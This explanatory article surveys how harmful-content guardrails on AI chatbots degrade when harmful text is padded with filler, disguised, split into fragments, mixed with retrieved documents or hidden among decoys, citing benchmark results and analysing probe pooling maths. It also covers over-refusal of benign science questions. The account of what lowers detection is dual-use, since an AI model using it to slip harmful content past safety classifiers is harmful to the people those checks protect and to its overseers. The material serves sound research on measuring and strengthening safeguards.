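# How harmful-content classifiers cope with padding, decoys and overload

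## What the classifiers do and how they can be loaded

A guardrail is a classifier that screens an AI system's input text, output text, or both, and flags whatever looks harmful. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also train their language models (the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude) to refuse dangerous requests, but that training fails too often, so they add guardrails. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model at Anthropic refused 14% of prompts designed to defeat refusal training, and over 95% once guardrails were added.

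Developers train and test guardrails almost entirely on short texts, as Chen, Wu and Hu point out in *LongGuard* (2026). In real traffic, however, a harmful passage can sit inside a long harmless document, arrive in pieces, or appear among thousands of harmless requests that resemble it. Sometimes the system receives more text than it has time to check. Network intrusion detectors and missile defences face similar problems.

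### The path of a request

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which household cleaners must never be mixed. An input guardrail scores the question before the model produces anything. If the score is too high, the system refuses and saves the computation an answer would need. Otherwise the model starts writing, and further checks can run while it writes or after it finishes. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails, sorts the designs by when they run and reduces the decision at each stage to "allow" or "block". A block replaces the answer with a stock refusal.

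Chatbots usually display an answer as they generate it, so a check that waits for the finished answer comes too late. The output classifier that Sharma and colleagues built gives a new score at every token (a word or part of a word). Each score predicts whether the full answer will turn out harmful, and the system cuts the answer off as soon as a score is too high. The safeguard also depends on the software around the classifier. During the team's bug-bounty trial, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer, and one report that appeared to show a general way past the guardrails depended on that error.

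OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a longer path for the company's flagship model. In higher-risk uses, a classifier monitors the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes to produce each word. If they suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer for a separate check, then blocks it if the check confirms the harm and resumes it otherwise. All conversations also pass through a fast topical classifier, which determines only whether the text concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. Flagged text goes to a slower "safety reasoner", a language model that sorts answers by threat category and blocks the high-risk ones. The question about cleaners might well reach the reasoner because it concerns chemistry, but it should then go through. Accounts that cross set risk levels can face deeper automated review and in some cases human review,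 with consequences ranging from extra monitoring to a ban.

When a classifier blocks a request, a weaker model can sometimes answer it instead. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its models Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and most blocked queries may get an answer from a less capable model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that users can turn off the switching. The conversation then pauses, and they can edit the message and try again. With GPT-5.6, the predecessor of Astra, OpenAI also gave users an easy way to retry on a weaker model.

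A guardrail's block and the model's own refusal are hard to tell apart from outside. According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, software that calls Fable 5 receives the stop reason "refusal" in both cases, and a second field shows which classifier was responsible. A count of refusals that ignores this field therefore combines the two.

### The kinds of guardrail

A fine-tuned classifier is a language model trained further on labelled examples to detect harmful content. Sharma and colleagues listed permitted and forbidden topics, had a model generate examples of each, and trained on those. The permitted list includes topics such as explaining high-school chemistry, because a classifier trained only on forbidden examples tends to flag harmless text on related topics as well.

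A prompted language model gets no such training. The operator gives a general-purpose model the text and instructions for classifying it. This is flexible but expensive. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that checking every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost of the service.

A probe is a small classifier that takes the monitored model's activations as input. The model computes these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that probes achieve accuracy comparable to a prompted model's with less than a ten-thousandth of the compute.

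An exchange classifier evaluates the model's output together with the input that led to it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) introduced one at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers++* to replace a classifier that evaluated only the input. The term refers to what the classifier evaluates, not how it is built, so an exchange classifier can also be fine-tuned, as theirs was. Operators also chain different kinds of classifier in a cascade, where one that needs little compute runs first and passes doubtful cases to one that needs more.

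### Counting the errors

Most guardrails give each item a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold, which somebody has to choose. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 requests are harmful. The base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful before any screening, is then 10%, which is unrealistically high for a public chatbot but keeps the arithmetic easy. The table shows how one imaginary guardrail handles these requests at three thresholds.

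| Threshold | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97 | 3 | 180 | 720 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 45 | 855 |
| 0.8 | 70 | 30 | 9 | 891 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail flags 90 of the 100 harmful requests, so its recall is 90%. It also flags 45 of the 900 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 5%. Precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful, is 90 out of 135, or 67%. If harmful requests became rarer, precision would fall steeply, but recall and the false positive rate would stay the same because each is measured on only one class of request.

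Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches seven of the ten missed requests but adds 135 false alarms. Raising it to 0.8 cuts false alarms from 45 to 9, but misses rise from 10 to 30. Some harmless requests score higher than some harmful ones, so a threshold low enough to catch those harmful requests also flags the harmless ones. Changing the threshold therefore reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. To reduce both, the developer needs a classifier whose scores for harmful and harmless requests overlap less.

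Developers tend to consider false alarms first when they set a threshold. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds so that the guardrail would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of missed detections and false alarms, giving the most weight to false alarms on unrelated traffic.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports an overall recall of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity. The test set was deliberately difficult, so these figures probably understate recall on plainer cases, but the guardrail still missed about one in five of the hard cybersecurity cases. Checking both prompts and outputs helped more in biology than in cybersecurity. In biology, recall was 87.7% from prompts alone and 89.7% from outputs alone, compared with 94.8% for the two combined. In cybersecurity,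 checking outputs alone reached 79.8%, so checking prompts as well added less than a point.

Outside testing also suggests a trade-off between missing harmful requests and refusing benign ones. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested two successive OpenAI models with their safeguards on, and OpenAI published the results. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 33.8% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 17.1% for GPT-6 Astra, while the share of benign requests refused rose from 1% to 4.7%. A stricter threshold would produce this pattern, but so might the change in the underlying model or the test's inclusion of answers that merely failed to help. A better classifier, unlike a stricter threshold, can reduce both kinds of error. The guardrail that Sharma and colleagues tested added 0.38 percentage points to refusals on production traffic. The later one by Cunningham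 and colleagues flagged only 0.05% of such traffic, and human testers found weaknesses in it less often than in any earlier system the team tried.

### Four kinds of load

Filler is harmless text that surrounds a harmful passage. It lowers the harmful share, the fraction of the input that the passage takes up, and can make a guardrail miss the passage even when the passage itself is clear. A 100-word passage makes up half of a 200-word message and 0.5% of a 20,000-word one. Chen and colleagues found that recall fell by about 50 percentage points on average across 15 guardrails as inputs grew from roughly 250 words to 32,000, while performance on harmless text hardly changed. They attribute most of the loss to dilution, meaning the drop in harmful share, rather than to length.

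Disguised content replaces telling words with harmless ones, as when parents call ice cream "the cold business" in front of a toddler. Scattered content is split into parts that don't reveal the whole, as when friends organise a surprise party as six separate errands. The guardrail misses harm in these cases too. Filler leaves the telling passage intact somewhere in the text, but disguised or scattered content has no such passage, and each part would score low even if the guardrail saw it alone.

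When Cunningham and colleagues tested Anthropic's earlier guardrails, they found that some requests were split into fragments across an innocent-looking context. Some answers made sense only next to the input, so a classifier that saw only the output could not interpret them. They developed the exchange classifier in response. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in it over 226,000 queries, compared with 13 over 695,000 for the earlier pair of separate classifiers. That is about half the rate, but with only two events the difference could be due to chance.

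Disguising a request also makes the model's answers worse, because the model has to work through the disguise too. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 32.3% and 49% under two such schemes. The gap between those two scores is worrying because it suggests that some disguises reduce performance much less than others.

Decoys produce the opposite error, a false alarm. A student who asks "How can I not bomb the test at school?" is worried about an exam, but a guardrail that reacts to the word "bomb" flags the question. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives this example when discussing XSTest, a benchmark of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary. The paper's guardrail wrongly flagged 4% of those prompts.

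A harmless request is harder to tell apart from a harmful one when the two share a whole subject than when they share only a single word. Kramár and colleagues chose cyberattacks as their test case partly because a request to attack a system looks very much like a request to defend it, and both look somewhat like ordinary programming. They measured false alarms on these similar but harmless requests, called "hard negatives", separately from false alarms on unrelated traffic.

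Graduate science questions seem to have triggered Claude Fable 5's safeguards. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the model's score on GPQA Diamond drops from 93.18% to 55.56% if refusals count as failures. The safeguards must therefore have intervened on more than a third of the questions. Nobody wrote these exam questions to provoke a classifier. Anthropic acknowledges false positives and says it is working to reduce them.

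The last kind of load is volume. A guardrail can receive more items than it has computing time to check. The operator decides whether it then fails open, which lets the unchecked item through and risks a miss, or fails closed, which blocks the item and usually stops something harmless.

Checking is expensive. The guardrails of Sharma and colleagues added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, and the first exchange classifier cost about 50% more than the system it replaced. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* acknowledges that a model working from a written policy is hard to scale to all content on a platform. OpenAI therefore uses smaller classifiers to choose what its own internal version checks, and sometimes runs the check alongside the answer so that the user does not have to wait. A check run this way may come too late. OpenAI admits that harm can occur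 before another monitor that runs alongside the model, one that looks for unauthorised actions by Astra itself, intervenes.

Human reviewers have even less spare capacity, and decoys take up their time just as real threats do. In the table above, if every flag went to a person, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 would increase the number of cases to review from 135 to 277, but only seven of the added cases would be harmful.

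This can happen without an attacker. A lawyer who pastes in a 200-page contract supplies filler, and so does a system that fetches web pages and adds them to the input. On the output side, Chen and colleagues point to reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which write thousands of intermediate tokens before they answer. Kramár and colleagues treat long inputs as ordinary in production traffic. They found that one established probe design flagged too much on long inputs, so length can cause false alarms as well as misses. Users experience false alarms as interruptions. OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity and long-running tasks by agents, which are models that carry out many steps by themselves.

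## How much padding lowers detection

Chen and colleagues measured how filler affects a guardrail by building long texts in which they knew where any harmful part was. They took about 15,200 short prompts and answers from 17 safety benchmarks, which had already labelled each one harmful or harmless, and placed each inside text from English Wikipedia. The resulting items came in eight lengths, doubling from 256 words to 32,768, with the labelled passage at the start, at the end, or at one of three points in between. Each passage appeared once in random Wikipedia text and once in text on a similar subject, which gave 30,400 items, 17,600 of them harmful. The guardrail gave one verdict on each whole item, which counted as correct if it matched the passage's label.

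Wikipedia has many articles on poisons and massacres, so the team first ran the filler through a set of guardrails and removed every piece that any of them flagged. This keeps the labels accurate, but it also means the remaining filler is unlikely to set off false alarms. Real documents aren't screened this way, so the benchmark probably understates false alarms on long harmless texts.

### Recall at each length

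The results fill 15 rows but cover 13 models, because two versions of a guardrail called Qwen3Guard appear twice each, once under a strict setting that treats its middle label, "controversial", as harmful and once under a loose setting that treats it as harmless. Recall fell in every row, and the average dropped from 73% at 256 words to 23% at 32,768. The average false positive rate fell by only about 1 percentage point. Chen and colleagues describe that change as a slight rise, but the rows of their table average out to a fall. The table here gives recall, in per cent, for eight of the 15 rows.

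| Guardrail | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 78.6 | 68.9 |
| PolyGuard | 91.9 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 74.4 | 50.3 |
| GuardReasoner | 88.4 | 78.5 | 63.3 | 50.2 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 87.9 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 62.8 | 33.5 |
| NemotronGuardV2 | 64.4 | 47.3 | 17.1 | 21.7 | 25.1 |
| LlamaGuard3 | 66.1 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 14.5 |
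| ShieldGemma | 41.5 | 21.6 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WildGuard | 86.4 | 76.3 | 13.7 | 2.3 | 0.1 |

Good recall on short texts evidently doesn't predict good recall on long ones. On short texts, WildGuard did slightly better than GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, the open version of OpenAI's policy-based guardrail. At the longest length, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard still caught more than two thirds of the harmful items, while WildGuard caught about one in 1,100. Most of WildGuard's loss came between 1,024 and 4,096 words, which is well within the length of an ordinary report or a long chat.

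Average recall never rises as the text gets longer, but Chen and colleagues' description of the decline as monotonic does not hold for every guardrail. NemotronGuardV2's recall rose from 17% at 4,096 words to 25% at 32,768, and recall for NemotronGuardV3 and LlamaGuard4 rose by less than 3 points at the last step. These increases are not a recovery, since NemotronGuardV2 still missed three quarters of the harmful items.

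Some of the measured loss is a formatting problem. These guardrails are language models that write out their verdicts, and on very long inputs some of them produce text that the testing software can't read as either "safe" or "unsafe". Chen and colleagues counted every unreadable answer as wrong, so it became a miss on a harmful item and a false alarm on a harmless one. At 32,768 words, this affected 40% of WildGuard's answers, 36% of NemotronGuardV3's, 7% of NemotronGuardV2's and 6.5% of GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's. WildGuard's detection collapsed even among its readable answers, which almost never flagged a harmful item. Unreadable answers matter more for GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, which lost only 15 points in total. They could account for 6 or 7 of those points if they fell evenly on harmful and harmless items. In deployment, the damage would depend on whether the operator's system allows or blocks content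 when it can't read a verdict.

Those four models are also the only ones whose false positive rate rose. In the other 11 rows it fell, by about 8 points on average. The nearly flat average therefore combines two opposite effects, formatting failures in a few models and a shift towards labelling items "safe" in all the rest. The shift was largest in ShieldGemma, which labelled every item safe from 16,384 words on and so had no false positives and no detections.

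A guardrail that drifts towards "safe" on long texts acts as if its threshold had been raised, so lowering the threshold for those texts might recover some of the lost recall. Comparing the two settings of Qwen3Guard-Gen gives a rough test of this. In the strict setting, recall fell from 88% on the shortest texts to 33% on the longest, but the false positive rate also fell, from 15% to 5%. The loose setting had a false positive rate of 4% on the shortest texts, with recall of 57%. At a similar false positive rate, then, recall was 24 percentage points lower on the longest texts than on the shortest, which is less than half the 55-point drop in the strict setting alone but still large. For this model at least, filler both shifts verdicts towards "safe" and makes harmful texts harder to tell from harmless ones.

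### Separating dilution from length

Adding filler both lengthens the text and lowers the share of it that is harmful. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues made another 8,800 items by repeating the harmful passage to fill the whole text, so that length varied but the text stayed entirely harmful.

| Text around the harmful passage | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 32,768 words | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
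| Harmless filler | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 points |
| More copies of the passage | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 points |

These averages count each of the 13 models once, with Qwen3Guard in its strict setting, so they are slightly higher than the averages over 15 rows. The two kinds of text already differ by 9 points at 256 words, because even a text that short is mostly filler if the passage is a one-line question. By 32,768 words they differ by 42 points.

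On the simplest reading, length accounts for 18 of the 51 points lost and dilution for the other 33, or about two thirds. The team's measurements inside six of the models also point to dilution. The split between length and dilution is rough, though. A text made of copies has harmful words throughout, and the guardrail needs to react to only one of them, so the repetition may hide some of the effect of length. But a passage repeated hundreds of times is unlike a guardrail's training data, and some of the 18-point loss may come from that unfamiliarity. Chen and colleagues also mention limits on how much text a model can take in.

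No experiment can fully separate these causes, because the harmful share is the amount of harmful text divided by the length. If the length changes, either the share or the amount must change too. The repeated-passage control kept the share fixed and let the amount grow.

Researchers disagree about whether length alone harms language models in general. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) describes an experiment that hid all the filler from the model but kept the relevant text just as far from the question. Performance still dropped by at least 7.9% with 30,000 hidden tokens, which suggests that distance does harm even without distracting text.

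In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) disputes that reading. Liu gave small language models a text that stated a secret code for some object, such as a river, and then asked for the code. With 32,000 tokens of visible neutral filler, one model still answered correctly at least 96% of the time. When Liu hid the same filler from the model, accuracy dropped to about 50%. Hiding text leaves a kind of gap that was absent from the model's training, so the gap itself may have caused the drop. Visible filler did lower accuracy, to between 11% and 21%, when it consisted of similar statements, some of which gave the same object a different code.

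Liu's result seems to conflict with LongGuard, where neutral filler greatly reduced detection. But the tasks are quite different, because Liu's question named the object to find, while a guardrail has to detect any kind of harm, in any wording, without being told which sentence matters. Liu also tested only models much smaller than most guardrails, on a single artificial task, and found that padding with blank space did hurt one model on exam questions. Length could therefore still account for part of the 18 points that remain in the repeated-passage control, but neither paper shows how much.

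### Harmful share, position and kind of filler

When the harmful passage took up at least half of the text, the guardrails in Chen and colleagues' main test caught 73.7% of harmful prompts and 83.5% of harmful answers. When it took up less than 0.5%, they caught 31.7% and 33.6%. The items with the smallest harmful shares were mostly also the longest, so these figures don't separate the effect of a small share from the effect of length.

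Position made more difference as the texts grew. Guardrails caught harmful passages more often at the very start or end of a text than in the middle. For prompts, that advantage was 7 points at 256 words and 31 points at 16,384. For answers, it grew from almost nothing to 18 points, but only for passages at the start. Those at the end were caught no more often than those in the middle. Chen and colleagues relate this to the format in which guardrails receive text, where instructions tend to come at either end of a user's message and the first words of an answer often show whether the model complied. At 32,768 words the advantage shrank, and recall for passages at the end of a prompt fell from 55% to 31%. Unreadable answers also became common at that length.

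Recall was 2 to 4 points higher at every length when the filler was on the same subject as the harmful passage than when it was random, with GPT-OSS-SafeGuard the only exception. Chen and colleagues suggest that related text keeps the risky subject active in the model's computation, while random text lets it fade. But all of the related text had passed the filter, so it was tame writing about a risky subject. The result therefore doesn't show how decoys, which look dangerous themselves, affect recall.

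Because most people don't send encyclopedia articles to chatbots, Chen and colleagues repeated the test on six of the guardrails using real conversations between users and chatbots, program code, and Chinese Wikipedia as filler. They inserted the same 800 passages into each kind of filler.

| Filler | Recall at 256 words | 2,048 | 32,768 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations | 68.7% | 44.0% | 27.3% | 41.3 points |
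| Program code | 83.7% | 66.0% | 49.0% | 34.7 points |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 71.7% | 51.0% | 38.7% | 33.0 points |

Recall fell steadily with all three fillers, so the main result doesn't depend on English encyclopedia prose. But even at 256 words, the guardrails' recall was 15 points higher in code than in conversation for the same harmful passages. Perhaps a harmful request stands out among lines of code and blends in among other people's requests. Conversation, the filler most like a chatbot's ordinary traffic, produced both the lowest recall and the largest loss. Each figure is based on only about 50 harmful passages, so differences of a few points, such as the one between the losses for code and for Chinese, mean little.

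### Picking harmful sentences out of a list

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, studied dilution by keeping the amount of harmful text fixed. They tested three medium-sized chat models (Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral), none of which is a dedicated guardrail. Each prompt was a numbered list of sentences, mostly from tweets and Wikipedia comments, and the model had to return the numbers of those that were toxic, offensive or hateful. They ran each setting 128 times, sampling new sentences each time.

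When Ghorbanpour and Fraser added harmless sentences around a fixed number of harmful ones, up to 200 sentences in all, the models found fewer of the harmful ones. Precision also fell, partly because each extra harmless sentence is another chance for a false alarm. The number of sentences the models listed stayed close to the true number of harmful ones, even though they picked more of the wrong sentences. They suspect that a list gives the model a fair idea of how many harmful sentences to expect but not enough evidence about which ones they are.

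When given one sentence at a time, the same models flagged far too many. Llama 3 caught 89% of the hateful sentences this way, but it flagged 71% of all the sentences when only 38% were hateful. When the sentences came in a list, the proportion it flagged was much closer to 38%. Some of the recall it lost in long lists therefore came from flagging fewer sentences overall, much like the drift towards "safe" in LongGuard.

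At a fixed length, both recall and precision rose as the harmful share went from 5% to 50%. A combined score that weights harmful and harmless sentences equally was best at around 25%, because at 50% the models made more mistakes on the harmless ones. Even the lowest share that Ghorbanpour and Fraser report for this experiment, 5%, is ten times the level at which LongGuard's guardrails missed two thirds of harmful passages.

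Explicit abuse was easier to detect than implied abuse, both in lists and in single sentences. Qwen2.5, for example, caught 87% of explicitly offensive sentences presented one at a time, but only 59% of implicitly offensive ones. In a long text, filler makes detection harder still, lowering an already low rate. LongGuard doesn't report explicit and implicit harm separately, so there could be a similar gap that its averages don't show.

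The two papers partly disagree about where harmful content is easiest to detect. Ghorbanpour and Fraser found that detection was best for harmful sentences in the first third of the list and worst for those in the last third, although Mistral did slightly better in the middle on two of the three datasets. In LongGuard, detection was good at the end of a prompt at most lengths. The tasks may explain the difference, since a guardrail in LongGuard gives a single verdict after reading the whole text, whereas Ghorbanpour and Fraser's models had to write out a list of numbers in ascending order and so dealt with the late sentences last.

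A longer list adds decisions as well as text. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) tested the effect of added text alone by keeping the number of items fixed and padding each one with irrelevant sentences, from about 136 tokens to 326 on average. Success rates hardly changed. Ghorbanpour and Fraser's models may therefore have struggled mainly because they had more sentences to judge. Their result supports the direction of LongGuard's, but the size of the drop doesn't apply to a guardrail that gives one verdict per text.

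### Adding retrieved documents

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents related to the user's question and adds them to the model's input. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) compared guardrails' verdicts on 6,795 harmful requests with and without five retrieved Wikipedia passages. It tested three generations of Llama Guard and two general-purpose OpenAI models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, prompted to act as guardrails.

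On average, the documents changed 10.9% of verdicts on requests. The steadiest model changed about 3% of its verdicts and Llama Guard 4 changed 24%. Of these changes, 72% went from right to wrong, and the share of harmful requests missed rose by 7.3 percentage points. She and colleagues also tested the models as output guardrails. They added documents only to the request and left the answer under judgment unchanged, yet 8.4% of verdicts changed. They checked 150 of those changes by hand and found that 64% were for the worse.

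A single document caused most of the changes, and going from one to ten added few. She and her colleagues conclude that length is probably not the main cause. But more documents did make Llama Guard 4 worse on requests. The share of its changes that went from right to wrong rose from 55% with one document to 95% with ten.

This plateau is surprising because recall in LongGuard kept falling as filler grew. Llama Guard 3 lost 28 points of recall there between 256 and 1,024 words, yet it was the steadiest of the three Llama Guards on requests with documents. The most likely reason is that a RAG prompt labels the documents as context and puts the user's request last, under the label "Question", so the guardrail can find the request however many documents come before it. Nothing marks the harmful passage in LongGuard. If this explanation is right, a system that tracks which text came from the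 user should detect padded requests better than LongGuard's figures suggest. It would lose this advantage if the harm were in one of the documents, which She and colleagues didn't test.

The team also tested the guardrails on 1,569 harmless requests that sound alarming. Adding documents changed about 14% of the input guardrails' verdicts on these requests, and two thirds of those changes corrected false alarms. So harmless text pushed verdicts towards "safe" for both harmful and harmless requests, as it did for most of the guardrails in LongGuard. An operator who looked only at false alarms would think that the documents had improved the guardrails.

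She et al. then replaced the relevant documents with random ones. Four of the five output guardrails became slightly steadier, by 1.4 to 2.6 points, while some input guardrails became steadier and others less steady. LongGuard found that related filler helps a little. Both effects are small and probably depend on the model. In both papers, for instance, the GPT-OSS family did better as an input guardrail with random text.

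Two simple remedies had little effect. When GPT-oss-120B reasoned at greater length, verdict changes fell by about 0.5 points on requests and 1.5 points on answers. The smaller GPT-oss-20B ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about a fifth of cases. Telling the guardrails to ignore the retrieved documents reduced verdict changes for most of them, but in four of the five models, a larger share of the remaining changes on requests went from right to wrong.

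### Artificial filler and real traffic

All of these experiments assembled their long texts from parts, which let the researchers vary one thing at a time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that tests on naturally occurring texts are still needed. It isn't obvious whether assembled texts make harmful content easier or harder to detect. A harmful request inserted into an article about medieval bridges abruptly changes the subject, which might make it easier to notice. Ghorbanpour and Fraser say their own lists may have been easier than real documents, because the models didn't have to follow harmful content through a flowing narrative.

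Using assembled texts also means assuming that the filler never changes what the passage means. The researchers labelled each passage by itself and kept the label after adding the filler. In a real document, the surrounding text often determines whether a passage is harmful. A threat quoted in a court judgment is harmless, and a harmless-looking shopping list may be worrying after ten pages about a grudge. A guardrail that changes its classification in such cases is working correctly, but these tests would count the change as an error.

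The share of harmful traffic that gets through depends on how long harmful inputs usually are, so LongGuard's 25% recall at 32,768 words is not an estimate of it. Long inputs would barely lower an operator's overall recall if nearly all harmful inputs were short, but they could lower it a lot if people often pasted in whole documents. None of these papers has data on how long harmful inputs usually are. They also tested models that anyone can download, not the guardrails that Anthropic and OpenAI run on their flagship systems.

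A test with more realistic material gave results that would not be expected from LongGuard's findings. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes a guardrail that the software company ServiceNow trained on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. ServiceNow tested it and several competitors on simulated agent workflows, also up to 32,000 tokens long, which mix user messages with plans, reasoning steps and calls to other software. The table compares three competitors' results on these workflows with their results on standard safety benchmarks, which consist mostly of short texts.

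| Guardrail | Recall, standard | Recall, workflows | False positive rate, standard | False positive rate, workflows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 68% | 23% | 5% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 86% | 46% | 14% | 2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) | 86% | 86% | 13% | 83% |

Llama Guard 3 and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard behaved roughly as they would with Wikipedia filler, missing much more but raising no more false alarms than before. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 kept its recall, but only because it flagged almost everything, including 83% of the harmless workflows. With LongGuard's filtered filler, only models that wrote unreadable answers raised many more false alarms. The workflows differ from the short benchmarks in content as well as length, so the comparison can't show how much of the increase in misses or false alarms is due to dilution. ServiceNow designed the workflow test, and its own guardrail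 scored best, with 77% recall and a 2% false positive rate.

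## Why the signal fades in a long text

A guardrail may process thousands of tokens but must give one verdict, so it needs a rule for combining many numbers into one, called pooling. Its effect is easiest to see in a probe, which scores each token separately before pooling the scores. Under some pooling rules, enough harmless text can cancel out a harmful passage. Other rules avoid this but produce more false alarms on long texts.

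### One passage under five pooling rules

Suppose a probe gives positive scores to harmful tokens and negative scores to harmless ones, and flags a text if the pooled score is above zero. A text contains a harmful passage of 50 tokens that score +4 each, and the rest is filler that scores −1 per token. The table gives the pooled score under five rules, all of which Kramár and colleagues tried in some form. In the formulas, n is the number of tokens and sⱼ is the score of token j.

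| Pooling rule | Formula | 200 filler tokens | 2,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n | 0.00 | −0.88 | −0.99 |
| Softmax attention | w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ, with wⱼ = exp(aⱼ) / (exp(a₁) + … + exp(aₙ)) | 3.87 | 2.94 | −0.06 |
| Exponential moving average | highest Eⱼ, with Eⱼ = αsⱼ + (1 − α)Eⱼ₋₁ and E₀ = 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Maximum | highest sⱼ | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Maximum of rolling means | highest (sⱼ₋₉ + … + sⱼ) / 10 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

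The mean fails first. The passage adds 50 × 4 = 200 to the total and each filler token subtracts 1, so 200 filler tokens bring the mean to zero. With 32,000 filler tokens, the mean is −0.99, almost the same as the −1 of a completely harmless text.

A lower threshold for long texts would recover only part of this loss. Suppose token scores have a standard deviation of 1. With 200 filler tokens, the harmful text's mean is 1.0 above a harmless text's, which is about 16 times the random variation in a mean of that many scores. With 32,000 filler tokens, the gap is 0.008, only 1.4 times the random variation. Documents also differ in subject and style, which could easily shift their average score by more than 0.008. Filler therefore lowers the score and makes it less informative, much as it did for Qwen3Guard-Gen in LongGuard.

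With softmax attention, the probe gives each token a relevance value aⱼ as well as a score, and the softmax formula turns the relevance values into weights that add up to 1. In the table, a harmful token's relevance value is 5 higher than a filler token's, so its weight is e⁵, or about 148, times as large. The harmful passage holds about 97% of the total weight when there are 200 filler tokens, 79% when there are 2,000 and 19% when there are 32,000.

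With attention, the pooled score reaches zero at about 29,700 filler tokens, 148 times as many as with mean pooling. Attention therefore delays dilution but doesn't prevent it. The passage's weight would stay constant only if its advantage grew by 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, each time the filler grew tenfold.

The other three rules depend only on the scores in one part of the text. The exponential moving average updates a running score at every token, weighting the newest token's score by α and the previous average by 1 − α, and the probe takes the highest running score. With α at 0.5, the running score climbs from −1 to 1.5 after one harmful token and to 3.8 after five. The maximum takes the highest single token score. The maximum of rolling means averages every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. Adding filler elsewhere in the text changes none of these results,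 but harmless tokens within a ten-token window can still lower the average for a very short harmful passage. For example, five harmful tokens and five harmless ones average only 1.5.

### The price of taking the highest score

If a text's score is the maximum of its token scores, every additional token gives a harmless text another chance to score high by accident. Suppose that harmless token scores are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. The chance that a score lies more than x standard deviations above the mean shrinks roughly like exp(−x²/2), so a text of n tokens contains about n × exp(−x²/2) scores that high. The highest score lies near the point where this number equals 1, which is √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean.

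At ordinary lengths this formula is about half a standard deviation too high, but it gives the growth fairly well. The highest score in a harmless text is typically about 1.7 at 200 tokens and 3.1 at 32,000. A threshold of zero would flag almost every text, so suppose the operator sets it at 3. A harmless text of 200 tokens then triggers a false alarm 0.6% of the time, and one of 32,000 tokens 64% of the time.

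The operator can raise the threshold for longer texts. Keeping false alarms at 0.6% for 32,000 tokens requires a threshold of about 4.1. The probe would still detect the harmful passage, because its scores vary around +4 and the highest of 50 such scores is typically about 6. Using the maximum score still works in this idealised case because √(2 ln n) grows very slowly.

In real harmless text, high scores are correlated and can far exceed what a normal distribution would predict. A long security manual, for example, contains entire paragraphs that resemble an attack, and a longer manual contains more of them.

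Averaging the scores of neighbouring tokens before taking the maximum removes many of the isolated high scores that harmless tokens get by chance. The average of ten independent scores varies about a third as much as a single score, so the highest rolling mean in 32,000 harmless tokens would be around 0.3 instead of 3.1, while the harmful passage would still reach 4. In practice the gain is smaller, because neighbouring tokens usually share some of their errors. Averaging also doesn't help when a whole harmless paragraph looks dangerous.

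### Attention inside full guardrails

The language models that serve as guardrails in LongGuard pool information through attention. A language model has hundreds of attention heads, each of which gives softmax weights to the earlier tokens and passes on a weighted mixture of their information. The verdict comes from the last token of the input, where the model scores each possible next word, including words such as "safe" and "unsafe". Information about a harmful passage can reach that last token only through attention, directly or by way of the tokens in between.

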